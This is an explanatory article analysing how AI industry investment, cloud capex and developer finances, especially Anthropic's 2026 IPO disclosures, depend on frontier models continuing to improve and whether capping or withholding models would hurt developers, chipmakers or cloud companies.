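# Does AI investment depend on continued capability growth? Commercial incentives to cap or withhold frontier models

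## What do capping and withholding mean, and who pays for AI development?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to businesses and the public. They reserve computing power years in advance because they expect demand to keep growing, and cloud companies, chipmakers and banks invest based on those reservations. In 2026, some developers delayed or held back models on safety grounds, which raised the question of how much this investment depends on models continuing to improve and reach the market.

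A developer that withholds a newly trained model because its staff judge it unsafe forgoes sales, may lose customers to a rival that did not wait, and still owes rent on its computers. A release that goes wrong can also hurt the developer. Rolfes, answering questions in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, mentions legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damaged trust among business customers. If the model is withheld, a cloud company that would have resold it loses its fee, while a chipmaker loses money only if the delay leads someone to order fewer chips, which may not happen.

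### Four ways of holding back

Training cost is what a developer spends, mostly on computing, to build a model before it has earned anything. Inference cost is what the developer spends to run the finished model, and it rises and falls with use.

A developer that adopts a capability cap does not train any model above a chosen level, so it saves the cost of training those models. The saving can be slow to arrive because developers rent much of their computing under contracts that run for years. However, a developer can immediately move machines from training to inference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its computing as one shared pool and has more demand than it can serve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In its present position, it could probably use the freed machines to serve paying customers. Sales of the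 existing models continue at least until customers want something those models cannot do or a rival sells something better.

Withholding means not releasing a model that already exists. The training money is already spent whether or not the developer releases the model. If the developer withholds it, it earns no sales from the model and pays nothing to run it for customers, but it can still get considerable value from using the model itself. By Anthropic's count, reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. A withheld model may therefore save its developer labour and speed up its research, unless staff consider it unsafe to use even inside the company.

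With a restricted release, the developer sells the model only to selected customers, or blocks some of its abilities. Anthropic did this with Mythos, a model that security teams used to examine their own code. The blogger eido-askayo (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries in June 2026. The developer recovers part of the training cost this way and pays for inference only where it has a paying user, but it also has to vet customers and turn some away, which can reduce its revenue. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate covers ordinary Claude sales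 rather than a restricted model, so it is only a rough indication that strict vetting costs a developer some revenue.

A developer can also slow progress without setting a ceiling. It still pays to train the next model, but later, and it keeps paying staff and rent in the meantime. Sales of the new model also start later. The Indian Express reported, citing Anthropic's prospectus, that the company postponed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. Anthropic also acknowledged in the prospectus that releasing increasingly capable models is essential to attracting customers and growing revenue.

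### Capability, lead, and who else holds back

That acknowledgement conflates two things. Absolute capability is what a model can do, measured against the demands of the work. Capability lead is how much better a company's best available model is than its rivals' models.

Suppose an insurer wants software that settles routine claims. If no model can do the job, no developer can make the sale until absolute capability rises. Once four developers have models that can do it, the insurer will buy from one of them, but which one, and at what price, depends largely on who is ahead. The definition includes the word "available" because an unreleased model gives its developer no lead that a customer can pay for.

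Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows why the distinction matters and how hard it is to measure. Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi attributes much of the slowdown to relative quality, since users disliked several of Anthropic's releases but were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If so, Anthropic lost ground even though none of its existing models became less capable. But thezvi also mentions a claim that customers use less AI in the summer, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, which would be a problem with the whole market rather than with Anthropic's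 rank in it.

Prices also provide some evidence about the lead. Price reductions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, and Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. Anthropic warned investors that customers could switch to cheaper models or open-source alternatives, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

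Whether a limit damages a developer's lead depends on who else accepts it. A unilateral limit is one that a single developer adopts while its rivals do not. Its own capability stands still or grows more slowly, theirs continues to rise, and its lead shrinks until it has none. A collective limit binds all the leading developers, by agreement or by law. Their ranking then stays roughly where it was, and what they lose is the new business that more capable models would have brought to all of them. (Companies that start out below a common ceiling can still climb towards it, so a collective limit does not protect the leaders' advantage over everyone for ever.)

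Investors and commentators quickly drew this distinction when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) includes remarks by the technology analyst Dan Ives, who argued that other developers can catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, and that China was not slowing. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that either everybody races ahead or everybody agrees to slow, and that without an announced moratorium on training, he did not believe anyone was slowing. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus fits that view, because the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does the same.

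### Following one dollar

Who loses from a limit also depends on where the money goes. Anthropic is a useful case because it published detailed accounts before listing on Nasdaq in November 2026, and OpenAI has not yet published any.

The money a business spends on Claude may well reach Anthropic through a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, bill them, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

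In that half-year Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on running Claude for paying customers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, was therefore about 85%, up from 12% a year earlier. After fees to partners and marketing, 66 cents remained, Tom's Hardware calculated. Computing for training, research and the company's own use of Claude cost at least another 36 cents. Salaries and other expenses exceeded what was left, and Anthropic finished the half-year with an operating loss of about 4 cents per dollar of revenue.

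Gross margin leaves out the cost of training, so a company with a high gross margin can still lose money overall. A high figure means that each extra sale of an existing model brings in far more than it costs to serve. Outsiders could not estimate Anthropic's gross margin well until the company disclosed how it divides its computing costs. Before then, for example, PitchBook (2026), a data company, had inferred a margin of about 44% for the second quarter.

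Computing costs as a share of revenue also change quickly. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reported that computing of all kinds cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, against $17.0 billion of revenue. That is 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from about 48 cents in the second quarter. Anthropic had run short of capacity and rented $5.0 billion worth at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to the amended filing examined in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

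Most of the money spent on computing goes to companies that own data centres. The largest are the hyperscalers, very large cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money, are called neoclouds. Anthropic rents from two of them, Nscale and Lambda. Hyperscalers and neoclouds buy chips and put up buildings, and this spending on long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. The company pays when it buys the asset, but accountants spread the cost over the years it is in use. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supply the chips, so their sales are their customers' capex.

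Current revenue from Claude customers does not cover the chips that the industry has ordered for later years, so lenders and shareholders provide the rest. In one arrangement, described by Hindustan Times, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backs the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion. Shareholders put in $81.3 billion when Anthropic listed (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). Another $26 billion came from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Several of Anthropic's suppliers are therefore also its part-owners, and critics call this circular because the same companies put money in and collect it again as rent.

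The chain of payments depends on take-or-pay commitments, contracts under which the buyer pays for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 on such terms, part of long-term commitments totaling about $900 billion. Its customers have promised much less. According to The Indian Express, about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use. Some large ones have agreed to minimum spending, but others can cut back at any time. Amodei has said the company could go bankrupt if growth came a year later than he had planned for.

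People who judge whether revenue will cover such commitments often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives a run-rate of about $68 billion, but its actual revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. This gap is misleading only if growth stops. Claims about what a new model earns also use run-rates. According to an unnamed source in a Reuters report relayed by The Paypers, OpenAI told investors that growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, with annualised revenue reaching $50 billion. OpenAI declined to comment. It had also cut prices on its cheaper models to raise usage, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from the release.

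### Why a slowdown can hurt a chipmaker and help a cloud company

A cloud company earns rent on all the capacity it has built and still runs, while a chipmaker earns money mainly when somebody adds capacity or replaces old machines.

A cloud company might collect $100 a year in rent, after running costs, and spend $80 of it on new data centres and chips, leaving $20. If progress slows, the company might spend only $30 a year, enough to replace worn-out equipment. It would then keep about $70 a year if its tenants stayed, while its suppliers' sales to it would fall from $80 to $30. Its cash flow would improve at once, but its profit would take longer to rise because it would still be depreciating the data centres and chips it bought earlier.

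Luria made this argument to Roytburg and compared it with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic. That decision let Amazon's cash flow surge as it filled the warehouses it had. Share prices moved broadly in line with his argument on the first trading day after Amodei's call. Luria expects neoclouds such as CoreWeave to suffer alongside the chipmakers. That seems plausible. Neoclouds also collect rent, but one that has borrowed to expand must use that rent to repay its lenders and has few other businesses to rely on.

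The argument depends on two conditions. First, tenants must keep paying for existing capacity, so existing models have to remain useful enough to fill the data centres. Second, all or nearly all developers must slow down. If only one stops training and its rivals expand to take its customers, that developer loses, but the cloud companies will probably keep building and the chipmakers may be little affected.

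Hyperscalers also have money at stake in the developers. Hindustan Times reported that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. Both also earn fees from selling Claude. If a slowdown made Anthropic less valuable, their losses would offset part of what they saved on construction.

Anthropic's own shareholders are more exposed. They bought into a public benefit corporation, which has an unusual legal duty to balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty gives directors some legal room to forgo a profitable release, but it does not reduce what the company owes its suppliers. If customers cut back during a long delay, Google still collects its minimum and Anthropic's shareholders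 bear the loss. SpaceXAI, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, is in a weaker position than Google because either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and SpaceXAI would then have to find another customer. If Anthropic could no longer pay the rent on the chips that lenders financed, Broadcom would bear the loss up to the amount of debt it has agreed to back, and the lenders would bear the rest.

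## How quickly does an AI model lose its commercial value?

Anthropic's computing contracts run into the 2030s, but most of the revenue that pays for them comes from models a few months old. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus, quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), that model versions released between April and September 2026 brought in over 80% of its revenue from July to September. Press reports, including Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026), shortened this to models less than six months old. The prospectus refers to "model versions", so a small update counts as much as a large advance, and Anthropic issues versions often. Rolfes' *Anthropic* (2026) found Opus 4.8 beating rivals on coding tests in early June. By October the company had also released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

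By a rough estimate, sales of Anthropic's older model versions fell by at least 28% in half a year, while the company's quarterly revenue more than tripled. Anthropic earned $4.7 billion from January to March 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), and all of it must have come from versions that existed before April. From July to September, those versions earned less than a fifth of the company's $17.0 billion, or at most $3.4 billion.

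It is harder to say why customers moved. They may have paid for abilities that the older versions lacked, or they may have wanted much the same service as before and received the newest version of it. Someone on Claude's $20 monthly plan pays the same fee whichever version they use. Customers who pay by use have a reason to move even if they don't care about new abilities, because Opus 5.5 cut their cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, as Rijo reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). A company with flat sales could report a share near 100% if it moved all its customers to a new version every spring.

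Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, takes the figure as a sign that new models drive growth, and Anthropic says that each new version of Claude has increased its sales. Increased spending by existing customers gives this some support. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were spending about $900. Customers would not spend nine times as much if they were only swapping one version for another. But some of the increase probably came from companies giving Claude to more of their staff, which they might have done with the older versions too. The 80% figure also comes from the quarter in which Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, so new models can clearly bring in a high share of revenue even when sales are disappointing.

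Both explanations are probably partly right, but we cannot tell from the 80% figure how much each contributes. Companies also have a defensive reason to keep releasing models, since a customer who is content with last year's abilities may still leave if a competitor offers better ones at the same price.

### Rivals and open-weight models

No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, Hürriyet Daily News notes. Sacra reports that many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a release changes which model is best for a task.

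Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, halves every six to 12 months. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro in June, 10.6 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By his estimate, a lead of that size would shrink to about five points within a year. He does not show how he arrived at this estimate, so it is better to treat it as a judgement than a measurement.

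Competition also comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On a capabilities index from the research institute Epoch AI, the strongest open-weight models were roughly four months behind their closed rivals in the first five months of 2026, and roughly six months behind on a stricter version of the index, according to *Anthropic Has No Moat* (Lasn, 2026). Lasn, a developer who uses Claude daily, argues that nothing keeps Anthropic's customers from leaving once a rival is as good and cheaper. He notes that Claude models held the top three places on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 in early November, but that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was fourth and only 1.5 points behind one of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

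Some of this catching up may come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities cheaply. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nobody outside those companies knows how much this improved their models. If the improvement was large, releasing a model also helps competitors replace it.

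A closed model can still have commercial value after an open-weight model matches its index score four months later. A business might care about reliability, security or the quality of support, which the index does not measure, and it needs time to test a replacement. The lag matters more for what the developer can charge. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so its price tends to fall towards the cost of running it. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that such models can set prices without winning much of the market. A buyer with a workable alternative can negotiate a discount and keep using the closed model, so the closed developer earns less and the open-weight developer earns nothing.

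### The falling price of a fixed capability

Researchers study AI prices by tracking the price of a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-3's. Developers usually charge per token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long. Nicolas (2026) cites two such estimates in *The moat is moot*. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that the price of GPT-3's level of performance fell from $60 per million tokens in 2021 to $0.06 in 2024, or about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimated a fall of about thirteenfold a year.

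Morningstar's more recent figures are a little lower. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Morningstar found that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. That is a 34-fold drop in just under two years, or six- to sevenfold a year.

These estimates need not conflict, since they cover different years and probably different levels of performance. OpenAI also had few competitors when it sold GPT-3, so some of the early fall in price may reflect lost pricing power rather than cheaper computing. Token prices are also an imperfect measure of what customers spend per task. Anthropic cut the token price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, but its customers' cost per task fell by 40%. If the 40% includes the price cut, Opus 5.5 must use about a quarter fewer tokens per task than Opus 5, and an index of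 token prices would miss half of the saving. Such an index can also overstate savings, because some newer models produce far more text while reasoning about a problem.

I would not put much weight on the exact rate, then, but a fall of at least several-fold a year in the price of a given level of ability looks fairly solid. The average customer does not necessarily pay several times less each year, because many customers move up to better models. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, two and a half times the price of Opus 5.5. A developer that keeps releasing better models can keep selling at the expensive end of the market while the price of each older level of ability falls sharply. If it stops releasing better models, everything it sells starts to lose commercial value.

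Expensive models also became cheaper in 2026. In July, OpenAI made one of its flagship models five times cheaper, according to Hürriyet Daily News. OpenAI has also won business from Anthropic by offering discounts to large customers, including the software companies Replit and Rippling, according to a report by The Information cited in Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

### How much usage has to grow

If the price of a given level of performance falls fivefold in a year, customers must buy five times as much of it to keep revenue constant. If they buy only three times as much, revenue falls by 40%.

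Economists describe how buyers respond to prices with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which volume rises when the price falls by 1%. Revenue rises after a price cut if the elasticity is above one, and falls if it is below one. For large cuts, a simple model treats the elasticity, *e*, as constant:

$$\text{new revenue} = \text{old revenue} \times f^{\,e-1}$$

Here *f* is the factor by which the price falls. If the price falls fivefold and the elasticity is 1.2, volume rises about 6.9-fold and revenue grows by 38%. If the elasticity is 0.8, volume rises only 3.6-fold and revenue shrinks by 28%.

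Profit is harder to maintain than revenue because serving the extra volume costs money. The table starts from Anthropic's serving cost of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue and assumes a constant serving cost per unit of work.

| Price cut | Volume needed to keep revenue level | Volume needed to keep gross profit level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.3 times |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
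| 50% | 2 times | 2.4 times |
| 80% (fivefold) | 5 times | 17 times |

In practice the cost of serving falls too, since prices fall partly because computing gets cheaper and models get more efficient. If cost falls as fast as price, the two columns are identical. The last row describes a developer that has to match a competitor's price without matching its efficiency, which is a realistic danger for a developer still selling an old model.

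So far Anthropic has met the revenue condition easily. Without its price cuts, third-quarter usage would have brought in about $17.6 billion, 52% more than the second quarter's $11.6 billion. The cuts reduced that by only about $600 million, or 3%. However, the Opus cut came in September, so most of its effect falls in the fourth quarter.

The evidence for the wider market is less encouraging. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written digest of a TechCrunch article, gives figures from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses. Spending on AI grew by only 1.5% over August and September, after 42% in July, while token use kept rising and OpenAI and Anthropic roughly halved some of their prices. If the average price had halved with spending nearly flat, volume would have about doubled, which looks like a price elasticity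 of one. The true response to price may be weaker, because demand was already growing quickly for other reasons. On the other hand, the cuts did not cover every model, and two summer months are a short period to judge from.

Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, is more confident. He told Hürriyet Daily News that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI as long as usage kept growing at its current pace. Usage would have to rise tenfold to offset a 90% cut, so his claim depends on how long that pace lasts. Even if total spending held up, the extra usage might go to whichever company sells the old level of ability most cheaply, which may not be the company that developed it.

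### Does a model repay its development cost?

A conventional software company can build a product and sell it for several years. OnlyCFO argues that Anthropic's gross margin of about 85% is therefore hard to compare with those of other software companies, because Anthropic spends much of its research budget replacing models that would otherwise stop selling. Counting half of research and development spending as a cost of sales would have lowered the margin for the first six months of 2026 to about 55.5%. The choice of half is arbitrary, as OnlyCFO says, but the calculation implies that Anthropic spent about 59% of its revenue, or $9.6 billion, on research and development in those six months.

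Anthropic's accounts do not split this spending by model, but they allow a rough test for the recent versions as a group. Those versions brought in more than $13.6 billion in the third quarter. If 66% of that revenue remained after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, as in the first half of the year, they contributed about $9.0 billion, nearly enough to cover all research and development spending in the previous six months.

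This test favors the new models because it counts sales that older versions might have made anyway. If revenue would have stayed at its second-quarter level of $11.6 billion without new releases, the releases added only $5.4 billion in the third quarter, or about $3.6 billion after the same costs. Anthropic would then need almost three such quarters to recover the $9.6 billion, and at the current pace it would have replaced many of the new models by then.

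The payback period therefore depends heavily on what customers would have done without the new models. If many of them would have left for a rival, $11.6 billion is too high an estimate of what the old models would have earned, and the new ones repaid their cost sooner. Both calculations also assume that third-quarter sales were as profitable as first-half sales, but they may have been less profitable because Anthropic had to rent so much short-term computing. And both count six months of research entirely as a cost of one group of models, although some of it will help with later ones.

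### What keeps customers in place

A business that builds a model into its software has to rewrite instructions, repeat tests and perhaps obtain new security approvals before it can change supplier. Rolfes thinks these switching costs last longer than any lead on a benchmark. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he says has 54% of the market for AI coding in large companies. He argues that customers have tied it so closely to their systems for testing software and checking compliance that they would not leave for a better model. Since he wrote, large customers have also started using more of Anthropic's products. According to Financial Express, more than half of those spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

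Lasn thinks companies can easily change model supplier. A company's data, instructions and software stay on its own computers, and in a simple program a developer can switch by editing the model's name and the address that receives requests. Anthropic can lose revenue even from programmers who keep using Claude Code, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have made their servers compatible with it. Programmers can therefore run a competitor's model inside the tool, although Anthropic does not support this. Morningstar, which owns PitchBook, does not count switching costs as a lasting advantage in its own valuation of Anthropic.

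The ease of switching models probably varies by customer. Changing the address to which software sends its requests takes minutes, but a bank that uses a model to review loans has to check that the new one makes acceptable decisions. Some large customers have nevertheless moved quickly. The financial company Revolut now runs an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, on its own chips as the default for about 2,000 engineers, and keeps Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for problems that GLM cannot handle. Customers may also switch for reasons other than a better model. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report relayed by Sacra.

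Contracts offer Anthropic little protection. At the end of September, its customers had committed to pay $13.8 billion that it had not yet earned, which is less than one quarter's revenue. Most ties of this kind also bind customers to Anthropic rather than to a particular model, so a company that cannot easily leave Claude Code can still move from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in an afternoon. Switching costs may help Anthropic survive a period with a weaker model, but they do little to keep customers on an old version once Anthropic offers a better one.

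Data on usage and spending give some idea of how much these ties matter. Vercel runs a platform that lets developers send requests to many models, so its users can switch with almost no effort. Open models handled more than half of the text on the platform in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Since its models handled less than half of the text, it must have earned at least roughly twice as much per token as the open models did.

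Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed nearly 400 business buyers and found a much slower shift. Lasn reports that open models' share of tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but they accounted for only 4% of spending. Closed models therefore brought in five to six times as much money per token. The gap between Vercel's figure and Menlo's may reflect switching costs, since the surveyed businesses have more to rebuild when they change models. It may also reflect harder work, for which cheap models are not yet good enough. Neither set of figures separates these two explanations.

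Both sets suggest that buyers sort their tasks by difficulty. AT&T cut the cost of some tasks by as much as 56% by sending them to cheaper models, with a 2% loss of quality, and wants open models to handle 60% to 70% of its queries, up from 40%. Difficult tasks stay with expensive models, and for those tasks customers have a reason to want the newest one. A frontier model that has fallen a generation behind therefore tends to lose routine tasks to open-weight models and difficult ones to its own successor or a rival's model.

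## How much future growth do AI spending and valuations assume?

Companies building AI data centres need them to earn money for years, but a model can earn most of its money within months of its release. So these companies are counting on customers for models that nobody has trained yet.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex that year. In January they had expected to spend about $640 billion. The table shows each company's forecast beside its free cash flow (the cash its business brings in minus capex). The cash-flow figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

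| Company | Expected capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Adding Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius brings the total to about $970 billion, based on figures in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), although Oracle's figure is for the financial year ending in May 2027.

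Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year, unless the industry agrees to slow down. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend as much as $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX plans to increase its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

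### Borrowing to build

The four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to be about −$163 billion in 2027. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects six large builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

Companies that spend more cash than they bring in have to draw on savings, sell shares or borrow. Hyperscalers sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026). LaC News24 reports that five companies sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The two counts probably cover different companies or kinds of bond, since otherwise borrowing would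 have fallen to about $24 billion in the third quarter.

Leases and purchase contracts come on top of the bonds. Meta, for example, financed $27 billion of a data centre in Louisiana through a separate company set up with the lender Blue Owl. Because that company does the borrowing, the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam* cites a Nikkei Asia study that put such off-balance-sheet commitments at $1.65 trillion for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, compared with about $1.35 trillion of reported debt.

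Lenders and landlords expect the same payment whether or not AI sales grow. The Business Times argues that borrowers based their plans on forecasts of accelerating spending, so they could struggle if spending merely stopped accelerating. This seems more likely to happen to a neocloud or Oracle than to Microsoft, which still pays for construction out of its own cash flow.

### What a year of spending has to earn

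A simple formula converts capex into the revenue it requires. Suppose a company spends *K* on equipment that works for *n* years and is then worthless, and its lenders and shareholders require a return of *r* a year. After running costs, the equipment must bring in this much cash each year:

$$\text{annual cash needed} = \frac{K \times r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. The table applies it to $700 billion, a little less than the four companies' capex for 2026, at a return of 10%. The last column assumes that electricity, repairs, staff and other operating costs take 40% of revenue, so the cash has to come from the remaining 60%.

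| Useful life | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $403 billion | $672 billion |
| 3 years | $281 billion | $469 billion |
| 5 years | $185 billion | $308 billion |
| 6 years | $161 billion | $268 billion |

These figures are somewhat too high, because buildings last much longer than chips. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. If the whole $700 billion were split the same way and the buildings lasted 20 years, the required revenue would be about $248 billion a year with five-year chips and $353 billion with three-year chips. Some of the spending is also unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of capex in the third quarter.

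However, the table covers only one year's spending, and the companies spend every year. If they spent $700 billion a year on equipment that lasted five years, the annual revenue they needed would rise by $308 billion each year, reaching about $1.5 trillion in the fifth. It would then stop rising, because new equipment would only replace old equipment.

The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold about $39 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is $157 billion at an annual rate, or about half of the $308 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to the builders, since much of the equipment they bought in 2026 is not running yet and Meta earns its return mostly by selling more advertising. Even so, cloud sales have to grow by considerably more dollars each year than they do now, unless the equipment lasts longer than five years or investors accept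 a lower return.

### Why better chips raise the bar

Alphabet's accounts assume that servers last six years. According to The Business Times, a graphics processing unit, the main type of AI chip, may earn enough to cover its costs for only two to five years. Owners usually retire a chip because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, not because it has broken. Customers will then pay less to rent the old chip, and eventually the rent no longer covers its electricity and upkeep.

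Suppose a chip rents for $100 in its first year and costs $40 a year to run. If the rent falls by 15% a year, the chip covers its running costs for six years and earns its owner about $175 after those costs. If better chips make the rent fall by 30% a year, it covers them for only three years and earns about $99, though the owner paid the same price for it.

Faster chip progress therefore helps future buyers but hurts current owners. When that progress lowers a chip's rent, the chip has to earn most of its money early. The formula above spreads the required cash evenly over the chip's life, so it understates how much the chip must earn in its first years.

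A shortage can keep old chips in use for longer. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Customers who cannot get new chips will rent old ones, so a three-year chip life is more a risk for later years than the situation in 2026. More efficient models can also keep old chips in use by getting more saleable work out of each one.

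Lenders face the same uncertainty about what an old chip is worth. In October 2026, a group including Bank of America and Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay about $16 billion and the lenders would lose about $14 billion. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA warned that these chips, which follow Google's designs, would be harder to lease to another customer than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

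### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Builders can point to signed contracts with AI developers as evidence that the revenue will come. Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, but published totals for them range from about $417 billion to about $900 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) gives the lowest total, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the highest. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) give figures in between. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) gives a smaller figure that covers only minimum payments.

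| Total | Source | What it counts | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| $417 billion | UA.News | Agreements with computing suppliers that start in 2026 or 2027 | Signed, on varying terms |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts, including those with SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda | A mixture of minimums and maximums |
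| $518 billion | IBTimes UK, citing Reuters | Expected spending over a decade, from a confidential draft | About 80% non-cancellable or due regardless of use |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News | The $417 billion plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 | The reserved part is less certain |
| $807 billion | The Indian Express, citing The New York Times | Computing power, chips and data centres, at their maximum cost | Partly conditional, partly cancellable |
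| $901 billion | EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations through 2045 | Contractual, but only some of it is due regardless of use |

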